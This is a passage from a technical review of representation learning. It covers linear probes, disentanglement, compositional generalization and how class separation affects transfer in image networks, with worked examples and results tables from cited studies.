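Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate, so the linear probe for colour does only somewhat better than this baseline. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses the directions they found. They flipped a disc's owner by adding one of these directions to the activations, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the direction reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

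A nonlinear probe can recover a factor that a linear one misses, but its success is harder to interpret. Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that a flexible enough probe can learn the task instead of reading out what the network has already computed. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish three properties: whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder it requires. Only linear decodability matters for fixed-feature transfer with a linear probe.

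### Missing features

If the network has discarded a factor, no probe can recover it. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) calculates how much this hurts transfer in a deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear functions between them and is simple enough to solve exactly. The network first learns a source task, predicting β_s · x from an input x with d random components. A linear probe then has to learn a target task, β_t · x, from n examples. Both β vectors have length 1, and θ is the angle between them.

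When training on the source task starts from very small weights and has unlimited data, every unit in the last hidden layer ends up computing a multiple of β_s · x. The network has dropped everything else about the input, because the source task didn't require it. The probe can therefore only rescale β_s · x, and its expected error is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target labels. The second term shrinks as n grows, but sin²θ remains. At an angle of 30 degrees it equals 0.25, so a quarter of the target's variation stays out of reach however many examples the engineer collects. A ridge penalty makes matters worse, since it shrinks the one useful weight.

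A network trained from scratch on the target task has no such limit, though it needs more examples. In one experiment by Tahir and colleagues, the inputs had 500 components and the label noise had variance 0.04. At 30 degrees, their formulas imply that training from scratch beats the probe with more than about 580 target examples.

Fine-tuning can restore the missing features. With more examples than input components, it reaches the same solution as training from scratch, so pretraining makes no difference. With fewer examples, pretraining helps if the angle is below 60 degrees and hurts if it is larger.

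The collapse to a single direction is an extreme case, since a network that distinguishes a thousand classes has to keep many more directions. But Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of small nonlinear networks, where the source task lacked some fraction of the target's features. The larger the missing fraction, the higher the remaining error, and the fewer examples training from scratch needed to outperform transfer. Pretraining that moved the features only part of the way towards the source task could remove this disadvantage.

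### Correlated factors in the training data

Even when each factor has its own unit, a probe may rely on the wrong unit. Suppose a new task is to predict s₁. Unit 1 computes s₁ plus noise of variance 0.5, and unit 2 computes s₂ with no noise. Both factors have variance 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.9.

Least squares chooses weights from the correlations it finds. The covariance matrix of the two units is

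| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Unit 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

and the target's covariances with the units are 1 and 0.9. Solving the two equations gives weights of 0.28 for unit 1 and 0.65 for unit 2. The probe relies mainly on the wrong factor, because a clean measurement of s₂ predicts s₁ better than a noisy measurement of s₁ itself does.

The next table shows its average squared error when the correlation changes after training. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

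| Correlation between s₁ and s₂ | Probe on both units | Probe on unit 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (as in training) | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| −0.9 | 1.84 | 0.33 |

If unit 1 had no noise, the probe would have used only that unit and made no errors, whatever the correlation. The failure therefore requires both a correlation in the training data and a noisy reading of the target, and disentanglement prevents neither. Disentanglement does make the failure easy to repair, because someone who knows that s₂ is irrelevant can delete unit 2. If a rotation had mixed the two units, a probe on both would make the same predictions, but deleting one unit would no longer remove s₂.

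In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) analysed a similar problem with mild noise on both measurements. At a training correlation of 0.8, the best probe for each factor gave a weight of 0.81 to that factor's own measurement and 0.14 to the other. Each probe explained 91.9% of the variance in the training conditions and 87.6% when the correlation was removed. The drop was largest with strong correlations and moderate noise.

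A common way to disentangle factors is to force their subspaces to be statistically independent. Funke and colleagues show that this makes the estimates less accurate when the factors are correlated, because accurate estimates of correlated factors must themselves be correlated. In their example, the requirement cut the explained variance to 69.8%, even in the training conditions. When they instead required independence only among inputs that share a value of one factor, the explained variance was 90.9% with or without the correlation.

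They also tested the idea on photographs of celebrities, chosen so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. An ordinary network failed to recognize 49% of the men who weren't smiling. Their method reduced this to 25%, but it requires specifying in advance which correlations are unreliable.

### Removing the background from pictures of birds

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried to repair probes on real networks by deleting the units that carried the wrong factor. They used Waterbirds, a set of nearly 12,000 pictures of birds placed on new backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a probe can do well by looking at the background. Worst-group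 accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background, shows whether a probe is relying on the background.

Darbinyan and colleagues had an outline of the bird in every training picture. For each unit of a frozen network, they measured how strongly it responded to pixels inside and outside the outline, and they kept only the units that responded most to the bird. To test whether the individual units mattered, they repeated the procedure after rotating the representation at random.

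Their other approach was to learn a better set of units by training a linear autoencoder to split the representation into three parts: one that predicts the type of bird, one that predicts the background, and one for whatever else is needed to rebuild the original activations. An extra term in the objective discouraged the bird and background parts from sharing information. They balanced the training pictures so that every combination of bird and background counted equally.

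The table gives worst-group accuracy for three networks.

| Probe | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Units that respond most to the bird | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| The same selection after a random rotation | 55.8% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Bird part, 20 main directions only | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
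| All units, trained on pictures with balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

The last row shows that the networks still contained the information. A linear probe on the original ResNet-50 units could reach about 83%, but training it on the correlated pictures produced a much worse solution. Deleting units closed only about a third of that gap, even when the outline of every bird was known. Deletion didn't help DINOv2, whose units mostly mix bird and background. Keeping 700 units changed almost nothing, and keeping only 100 cut worst-group accuracy to 79.8%.

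The autoencoder did better, even though it is linear and a linear probe could do the same computation without it. This suggests that the mixing was largely linear, as in the rotated version of the two-unit example. A good probe existed despite the entanglement, but the entanglement made the background much harder to remove. Some of the improvement may come from the balanced pictures used to train the autoencoder, rather than from separating the parts. The results also cover only one data set and one way of fitting the probe, and Darbinyan and colleagues note that other methods can give higher worst-group accuracy.

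### Why an untrained network can pass a probe test

A linear probe can fail to find a factor that is present, and its success is weaker evidence than it appears. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a wide enough network with random weights can pass the same test.

Each unit of such a network computes a random nonlinear function of the input. A weighted sum of enough random functions can approximate almost any smooth target, much as a sum of enough waves can approximate almost any curve. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a good linear probe for k factors exists, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of units d satisfies

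d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

where K limits the size of each unit's activation, R measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the input, and ε is the permitted error. The network needs no training, only enough units.

A probe can therefore succeed on two very different kinds of representation. In one, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the activations are mostly a linear function of the factors. In the other, the probe can read the factors, but they account for only a small part of the variance in the activations. For example, if 100 units have equal variance, and two carry the two factors while the other 98 carry unrelated signals, a probe can read both factors perfectly even though they account for only 2% of the variance.

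Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to tell these cases apart:

- *Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the factors. The resulting reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that is linear in the factors, or 0.02 in the example with 100 units. It has a ceiling, because r factors can explain no more than the variance along the representation's r strongest directions.
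- *Spectral concentration* measures how far those r strongest directions are themselves linear functions of the factors.
- *Out-of-distribution generalization* measures whether a probe trained under one set of conditions still works under another.

They first tried these tests in a simulation with two factors. Fixed random waves turned each pair of factors into 256 numbers, and a small network had to process the numbers so that a linear readout could report the factors. These are the results with 1,024 units:

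| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that it matters because a readout needs large weights to pick up a faint signal, so the penalty favors strong representations of the factors. Probe scores don't show how strongly the factors are represented, since even the untrained network allowed near-perfect probes once it was about 100 units wide.

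The test of pretrained networks used 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, under the sea and the Wild West. Every scene contained four people and two animals, and the probes predicted their positions. The table compares six vision transformers (a common design of image network) with untrained copies. The last column shows the correlation between true and predicted positions when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other. Each cell gives the result for the pretrained network first and the untrained copy second.

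| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

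Pretraining raised the reverse R² roughly seven- to elevenfold, so the networks had learned something that random features lack. But the positions still accounted for only about a quarter to two-fifths of the variance that the ceiling allows. Spectral concentration was 0.21–0.27, compared with 0.04 or less without training. Results were similar for photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, where DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28–36% of the ceiling and their untrained copies reached 7–11%.

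A low reverse R² isn't necessarily a defect. A general-purpose network has to represent much more than the positions of six figures, so no small set of factors should dominate its representation. In the table, reverse R² has no clear relation to how well a probe transfers between styles. The large DINOv3 has the lowest reverse R² of the six models and the highest correlation across styles.

A high reverse R² doesn't prove learning either. On dSprites, where each image shows a single plain shape, the untrained base DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the pretrained one 0.09. In such simple images, the factors account for much of the variation in the pixels, and Kutluozen and colleagues explain that an untrained network whose representation stays close to the pixels keeps this property. Changing how the factors were coded as numbers also changed whether the pretrained or the untrained network scored higher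 in two of six pairings of a network with a set of simple images.

Raw pixels are a useful baseline for linear probes. On the two-style scenes, a linear probe on shrunken images predicted position with an R² of 0.995, higher than on any of the pretrained networks. So a score of 0.91 for position is no evidence that a network has made position easier to read.

Garg proposes a general correction that compares each probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that some simple part of the input already allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The corrected score is

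(probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task in which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the new data came from a different distribution, the R² of one probe fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less of the relevant information, not because the representation transferred badly. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the corrected score went from 0.78 to 0.82, which means the representation captured as much of the available information as before.

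## Transfer to unseen combinations of familiar factors

Someone who has seen red squares, blue squares and red hearts will recognize a blue heart the first time they see one. Researchers call this compositional generalization, where the value of each factor is familiar and only the combination is new. To test a network for it, they train the network on some combinations and test it on the others.

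| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | training | training | held out |
| Heart | training | held out | training |
| Ellipse | held out | training | training |

Every shape and every colour appears somewhere in the training cells. If the whole green column were missing, the test would measure extrapolation, because no training picture would contain green.

As factors are added, the number of combinations soon becomes too large for a training set to cover. Six factors with ten values each have a million combinations but only 60 individual values, so a network that handled each factor separately would have far less to learn. Many researchers therefore expected disentangled representations to help with unseen combinations.

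### Drawing the missing pictures

Early results seemed to support the idea that disentangled representations help networks handle unseen combinations of familiar factors. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes an autoencoder that was trained on handwritten digits with certain combinations left out, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, and could still reconstruct the missing ones. But the experiment didn't vary how disentangled the representation was, so an entangled one might have done just as well.

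Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, made that comparison. They trained six variational autoencoders, some with strong pressure to disentangle and some with none, and asked them to redraw pictures from combinations they had never seen. They also trained a decoder (the part that draws) directly on the true factor values, which gave it a perfectly disentangled input. On dSprites, the set of simple shapes, they ran three kinds of test:

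| Test | Left out of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One combination | Ellipses in the bottom-right corner, within one range of sizes and rotations | All models succeeded |
| A range of combinations | All squares in the right half of the picture | All models failed |
| Extrapolation | Every shape in the right half | All models failed |

Disentanglement made no difference to which tests a model passed. The pattern was the same on 3DShapes, a set of computer-drawn rooms. But the models failed in different ways. When asked for a square on the right, the more entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Even the decoder that received the true factor values could not draw the missing squares.

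Montero and colleagues think the models succeeded at the easiest test because the training set contained ellipses very similar to the missing ones. They had divided each of the five factors into three ranges, giving 243 cells, and removed only one, so similar ellipses remained in the others. Leaving out every square from half the picture takes away such similar examples.

Redrawing a picture might not sufficiently encourage a network to recombine factors, so another experiment used a task that requires it. The network had to change one picture to match a second picture in a single factor, such as shape. It learned highly disentangled representations without any extra pressure to do so, but it still failed the harder tests. Its reconstruction loss, where lower is better, rose from 50 in training to 346 when a range of combinations was missing from the training data.

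*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) reports another negative result. Its training data were random samples covering 70% of the factor combinations, according to Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026).

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) argues that leaving out one corner of the grid is a shallow test, because a test picture can share all but one of its relevant factor values with a training picture. It also notes that Montero's group studied only unsupervised networks and networks that represent each object separately.

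A more important limit for transfer is that drawing a square on the right is a different task from recognizing one. The decoder trained on true factor values had no encoder, so its failure can't be a failure of the representation. A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), examined whether the encoder or the decoder caused the failure. According to the summary of that work in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), models can achieve high disentanglement and still fail on new combinations when the factors interact. Shape and rotation interact, for example, because the effect of a rotation on the pixels depends on the shape.

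### What a linear probe needs

Uselis and colleagues, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study recognition instead of drawing. They take a frozen network and train one linear probe for each factor, which they call a concept, on part of the grid. Then they ask what the representation must look like if the probes are to work on the whole grid. Their theorem has three premises:

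- *Divisibility*: the probes divide the space so that every combination has a region of its own. Three yes-or-no concepts cannot meet this condition in a layer with two units, because three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions and there are eight combinations. In general, k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has.
- *Transferability*: after training on any valid training set, the probes classify every combination correctly, including the missing ones. This premise implies divisibility.
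- *Stability*: probes trained on different valid training sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem applies to k concepts with two values each, and to two kinds of valid training set. One kind contains any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is one more than half of all combinations. The other contains only a starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept, for a total of k + 1. With two concepts, any three of the four combinations satisfy both rules.

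The probes must also learn by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual way to train a classifier. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, this training gradually moves the boundary towards the maximum-margin position, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

Under these conditions, the representation of every picture is a sum with one part per concept:

h = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

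Each part depends only on the value of its own concept, and the difference between a concept's two parts is perpendicular to that of every other concept.

For squares and hearts in red and blue, the four representations therefore form a rectangle. Each representation is the sum of a shape part and a color part, so changing blue to red shifts the representations of the square and the heart by the same vector, and the four points form a parallelogram. The second condition makes its angles right angles.

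A small calculation shows why the angles matter. Suppose the blue heart is at (0, 0) and changing a heart to a square adds (2, 0). In one layer, changing blue to red adds (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the shape direction. In another, it adds (1.5, 2), which is tilted towards the shape direction. We then train a maximum-margin probe for shape on three of the four pictures and test it on the fourth. A positive score means "square", and the nearest training examples score +1 and −1.

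| Held-out picture | Score with right angles | Score with tilted directions |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 |
| Blue square | +1 | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Red heart | −1 | +0.5 (wrong) |
| Blue heart | −1 | −1 |

When the probe is trained on the tilted layer without the blue square, the two closest training pictures with different shapes are the red heart, at 1.5 on unit 1, and the red square, at 3.5. The probe puts its boundary halfway between them, at 2.5. The blue square lies at 2, on the hearts' side, so the probe classifies it as a heart.

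A probe on the tilted layer would make no mistakes if it were trained on all four pictures. Overlapping directions amplify noise even when the training set includes every combination, but here they cause errors without any noise because the training set is incomplete.

Someone who knew that the parts add up could still calculate the missing picture's position. Starting at the red square, subtracting the red heart and adding the blue heart gives (2, 0), where the blue square belongs. They could then train on this point too. Uselis and colleagues prove more generally that if the training cells are enough to recover the parts, it is possible in principle to build working probes without right angles, although ordinary training does not do this by itself.

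### From the premises to the rectangle

The proof relies on training sets that contain a starting combination and the combinations that differ from it in one concept. In such a set, only one picture has the minority value of a given concept. For example, if the set contains a red square, a blue square and a red heart, the heart is the only example of its shape. A maximum-margin boundary always has at least one nearest example on each side, so the heart, as the only example on its side, must score exactly −1.

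Changing the starting combination changes which picture is the lone example. By stability, the probe is the same whichever training set produced it, so every heart in the grid scores −1 and every square +1, regardless of colour.

The probe's weight vector also points along the shortest line between the two classes. Because the scores are equal, this line connects two pictures that differ only in shape, whatever colour they share. Changing the shape therefore always moves the representation by the same vector, so the representation is the sum of a shape part and a colour part. Changing the colour never affects the shape score, so the colour direction must be perpendicular to the shape probe's weights, and therefore to the shape direction.

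The converse also holds for two-valued concepts. If the representation is a sum of perpendicular parts, any valid training set produces the same correct probes, as in the middle column of the table.

### How much depends on stability

Stability is the strongest of the three premises. Uselis and colleagues motivate it by saying that retraining the probe on another valid training set should not shift its prediction for a picture of a cat towards "dog". But this mainly supports stable labels, whereas the theorem requires identical probabilities.

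Labels can transfer perfectly even when the shape and colour directions aren't at right angles. Suppose that in the two-unit example, changing blue to red adds (0.5, 2), a milder tilt. The shape probe then scores a missing blue square at +0.5 and a missing red heart at −0.5, so it labels both correctly. The colour probe also labels every missing picture correctly. This layer passes every transfer test, although its shape and colour directions meet at 76 degrees. It violates stability only because the scores vary between +0.5 and +1, or between −0.5 and −1, depending on the training set.

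Without stability, representations also need not be sums of one part per concept. Uselis and colleagues construct representations of two concepts that no such sum reproduces, even though probes classify every combination correctly. This is possible however many values each concept has. They argue that such representations are fragile because boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to the data, some regions can be extremely thin, and retraining on other combinations can change the boundaries completely.

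That is a good reason to want some stability, but not necessarily exact stability. The paper calls the premise an idealization and leaves approximate versions to future work. The theorem doesn't establish how far a real network can depart from the ideal representation before transfer suffers.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close existing networks come to this ideal. They tested several versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned pictures, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. The main data sets were dSprites with added colours; MPI3D, which contains photographs of objects; and PUG-Animal, which shows computer-drawn animals in 64 settings.

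They estimated the part for a value such as "red" by averaging the representations of all red pictures and subtracting the overall average. Then they added up the estimated parts for each picture and calculated R², the share of the variation in the representations that these sums explain. Their version of dSprites has 180,000 combinations but only 49 factor values, so a perfect score would mean that 49 vectors account for all 180,000 representations.

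They rescaled the data so that a few strong directions could not dominate, then calculated R² only within the directions that the probes use. In one of their examples, a representation with no information about one of its two concepts had an R² of 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after it. So even after rescaling, a moderate R² doesn't guarantee that the network represents every concept.

| Measure | Pretrained networks | Untrained network |
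|---|---|---|
| R² for the sum of parts | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Average overlap between directions for different concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |

The overlap is the absolute value of the cosine, so 0 means a right angle. Directions for different concepts are much closer to right angles in the pretrained networks than in the untrained one, but two random directions in 768 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.03 on average. Directions for values of the same concept overlap far more, by 0.53–0.55. The contrast is weaker on ImageNet-AO, a set of pictures described by an adjective and a noun. One CLIP network had an overlap of 0.07 between adjectives and nouns, compared with 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives.

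The networks with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations. This held on all three main data sets, with probes trained on from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although the trend flattened where accuracy was already nearly perfect. It also held when the researchers replaced trained probes with CLIP-style text prompts, such as "A picture of a small object". They show the relationship in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient.

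As with the disentangled autoencoders, informativeness could explain this correlation, because the comparison doesn't match networks on how much information they hold about each concept.

These positive results don't contradict the failures that Montero and colleagues found. Their study removed combinations from the training of the whole model. Here, the missing combinations were new to the probe, but the encoder might have seen them during pretraining. Dittadi and colleagues found that a similar difference mattered for transfer to new colours. Exposure during pretraining is less likely to explain the results on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO, which appeared after the CLIP models and contain many unnatural combinations. The theorem also covers only linear probes, so it doesn't guarantee that a nonlinear decoder can generate images of new combinations, even from a perfectly disentangled input.

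### When the answer depends on the combination

A representation with a separate part for each factor makes individual factors easy to recognize, but it limits what else a linear probe can learn. The probe can't separate red squares and blue hearts from blue squares and red hearts, because it gives both groups the same average score. A probe on s and s × c can't recover colour for the same reason. Separating groups defined by combinations of factors, as in the first example, requires a nonlinear classifier or a representation that also encodes the combination.

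*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) measures the loss from ignoring such interactions. In its simulated task, hidden variables determine how likely each of several binary signals is to be on, and a network must infer the value of one variable from a series of observations.

Suppose a signal depends on two hidden variables, shape and colour. For a square, the signal is on 90% of the time when the colour is red and 10% when it is blue. For a heart, it is on 50% of the time for either colour. Averaged over colour, the signal is on half the time for both shapes, so an observer who considers only shape learns nothing from the signal.

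An observer who tracks shape and colour together can do better. The first "on" signal doesn't change the probability of a square, but it makes a red square more likely than a blue one, and that changes the meaning of the next signal. The probability of a square is 62% after two "on" signals and over 99% after ten.

Factorization regret is the gap between these two observers' beliefs about the target variable:

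D_KL(belief from tracking variables jointly ‖ belief from tracking them separately)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the example, the regret is 0 after one "on" signal, 0.03 after two and 0.66 after ten.

Schwarcz compared two kinds of recurrent network, which carry a memory from one observation to the next. Training adjusted all the weights in the first kind. In the second, an echo state network, training adjusted only the input and output weights, and the recurrent weights kept their random starting values. With two or three interacting variables, the fully trained network matched the observer who tracks them jointly. The echo state network became overconfident and did no better than the observer who tracks them separately. With a single variable, the gap between the networks disappeared.

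The echo state network's beliefs about the two variables also became entangled as observations accumulated. The main directions of variation in its beliefs distinguished the variables after one observation but not after 30. The fully trained network kept its beliefs about the variables separate throughout, but it needed information about the combination to do so, because its memory has to include how the two variables depend on each other to update each belief correctly.

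In a further experiment, Schwarcz tested unseen combinations directly by creating a world of up to 500 variables, two of which mattered at a time, and setting aside a tenth of them for testing. During training, each test variable could appear with an ordinary variable but never with another test variable. The system learned a set of vectors for each variable and used them to calculate how any two variables would interact, so it could make predictions about pairs that were absent from training. It generalized to these pairs when there were 500 variables, but when there were too few, the same method learned the training variables and failed on the test ones.

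## Entangled classes: how class separation affects transfer

Most image networks that engineers reuse learned to sort pictures into classes, not to separate factors. This training pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, which makes the original task easier, but a new task may group the pictures differently. Tighter classes go with worse transfer in some experiments and better transfer in others. Most of this disagreement arises because the experiments measure different classes or measure spread in different directions.

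### Measuring class entanglement

Frosst and colleagues measure class entanglement with the soft nearest neighbor loss. Take a batch of b pictures with representations h₁ to h_b. For each picture i, imagine picking one of the others at random, with closer pictures more likely. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the pick belongs to the same class as i:

loss = −(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_(j≠i, same class) exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖²/T) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−‖h_i − h_k‖²/T) ]

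The temperature T controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. At a low temperature only the nearest neighbours matter, while at a very high one all the other pictures are equally likely.

The network from the first section whose units compute s and 3c gives a small example. It places the red square at (1, 3), the red heart at (−1, 3), the blue square at (1, −3) and the blue heart at (−1, −3). From the red square, the squared distances are 4 to the red heart, 36 to the blue square and 40 to the blue heart. At T = 10, their weights are 0.670, 0.027 and 0.018. If the classes are shapes, only the blue square counts as a match, and the probability of picking it is 0.027/0.716, or 4%. If the classes are colours, the red heart is the match, with a probability of 94%. The other three pictures give the same results by symmetry, so the losses are:

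| Classes | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 32.0 | 3.27 | 1.21 |
| Colours | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

Frosst and colleagues use the lowest loss over all temperatures to avoid choosing one. This loss is 0 for colours and 1.10 for shapes, and 1.10 is also the loss for picking a neighbour at random.

So the shape classes are thoroughly entangled even though each factor has its own unit. Shrinking unit 2 to a ninth of its size would disentangle them without adding any information about shape. A class can also have a low loss if it forms several separate clusters, as long as each contains only that class.

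### Entangling classes on purpose

Frosst and colleagues used this loss to track entanglement in the last block of a ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-10. Entanglement fell sharply at first in every layer, then rose again in all except the block's output layer, where it kept falling. They concluded that the earlier layers were finding features that several classes share.

They then added a reward for entanglement in the hidden layers to the usual training objective. Test accuracy rose slightly on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and on pictures of clothing the average rose from 90.25% to 91.06%. An automatic search over 64 training runs, which could either reward or penalize entanglement, selected a large reward. On photographs of house numbers, the entangled network started to overfit about 5,000 steps later than the ordinary one.

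Frosst and colleagues suggest that entanglement makes the hidden layers keep similarities unrelated to class. When a picture fits none of the classes, a layer that groups pictures only by label gives little information about it, but one that also groups them by other shared properties can still place it near similar pictures.

The same idea could explain why outliers became easier to recognize. The test for outliers finds a picture's nearest training examples in each hidden layer and counts how many belong to the class the network predicts. A low count suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. When Frosst and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 photographs to networks trained on house numbers, the ordinary network placed many of them close to the digits and classified them confidently, while the entangled network put them in a separate cluster.

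These experiments didn't test transfer. They entangled the hidden layers of networks whose outputs still had to separate the classes. A linear probe is usually trained on the last hidden layer, where the pressure to separate classes is greatest.

### Better classifiers, worse probes

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured transfer from that layer in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, with eight networks for each of nine objectives. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on eight other image datasets.

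Their index of class separation is

1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

where the distance between two representations is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The index is 0 if pictures of the same class are as far apart as any others, and 1 if each class shrinks to a single direction.

The table compares the objectives, using a set of car photographs as the new task. Softmax cross-entropy is the standard objective.

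| Objective | What it changes | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, linear probe | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | – | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | Asks for slightly less than full confidence | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
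| Dropout | Switches off random units in the last hidden layer | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Logit normalization | Rescales the class scores to a fixed overall size | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 91.2% |
| Extra weight penalty | Penalizes large weights in the output layer | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Logit penalty | Penalizes large class scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | Scores each class by angle, ignoring length | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
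| Squared error | Pushes each class score towards a fixed target | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Every alternative beat the standard objective on ImageNet, although the gain for squared error was too small to rule out chance. They all also produced tighter classes and had lower linear-probe accuracy on cars. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy on the eight new tasks was −0.93.

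The objectives differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. This temperature is unrelated to the one in the soft nearest neighbor loss, and raising it tightens the classes. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased class separation from 0.634 to 0.770. Probe accuracy fell from 38.6% to 25.7% on cars and from 78.3% to 63.2% on flowers. This is better evidence than the comparison between objectives because the type of objective and the accuracy on the original task stayed the same.

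Fine-tuning removed most of the differences. Average accuracy across the eight tasks ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4%. The main exception was a dataset of scene photographs, where the cosine softmax network reached 56.9% and the standard one 63.4%. Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer and found that the training objective affected only about the last third of the layers, which fine-tuning changes substantially anyway.

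Tight classes did help when the new task used the old classes. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the output layers and trained new ones on 40,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks had not seen in training. The networks with tighter classes did better, and the standard one did worst. Most of the alternative objectives also slightly beat the standard one on a set of cat and dog photographs, a partial exception to the main pattern, because 25 of the set's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe tight representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training pictures.

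### What tight classes discard

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, illustrate the mechanism with an extreme case. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of picture into two groups, such as animals and objects, with five kinds in each. If it maps every animal to one point and every object to another, a probe can output only two labels. Each label is correct for at most one of the five kinds in its group, so accuracy on the original ten kinds can't exceed 20%.

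In real networks, the differences within each class shrink on new pictures but don't disappear. Hui and colleagues found that the spread within classes shrank almost to nothing on the training pictures in many of their experiments, but it never shrank that far on the test pictures.

Shrinking the difference between classes can harm transfer nearly as much as erasing it. Suppose training on shape leaves a network with two units that compute s and 0.1c. Without noise, a linear probe can read the colour perfectly by giving the second unit a weight of 10. But if each unit also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the colour signal is no larger than the noise, and even the best probe gets the colour right only 84% of the time. If the units computed s and c instead, with the same noise, the probe would almost never be wrong.

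Hui and colleagues also tested a milder version of their example. They trained a ResNet to tell vehicles from animals, with four kinds of each, saved it at several points during training, and fine-tuned each saved copy to recognize all eight kinds. The copies with tighter classes ended up less accurate. The same happened when they trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones and then fine-tuned it to recognize all ten. Training on two broad classes does much less to preserve fine distinctions than training on a thousand, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the small effect of fine-tuning in the ImageNet experiments. The tighter copies had also trained for longer, so tightness may not be the only cause of their lower accuracy.

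### When collapsed classes help

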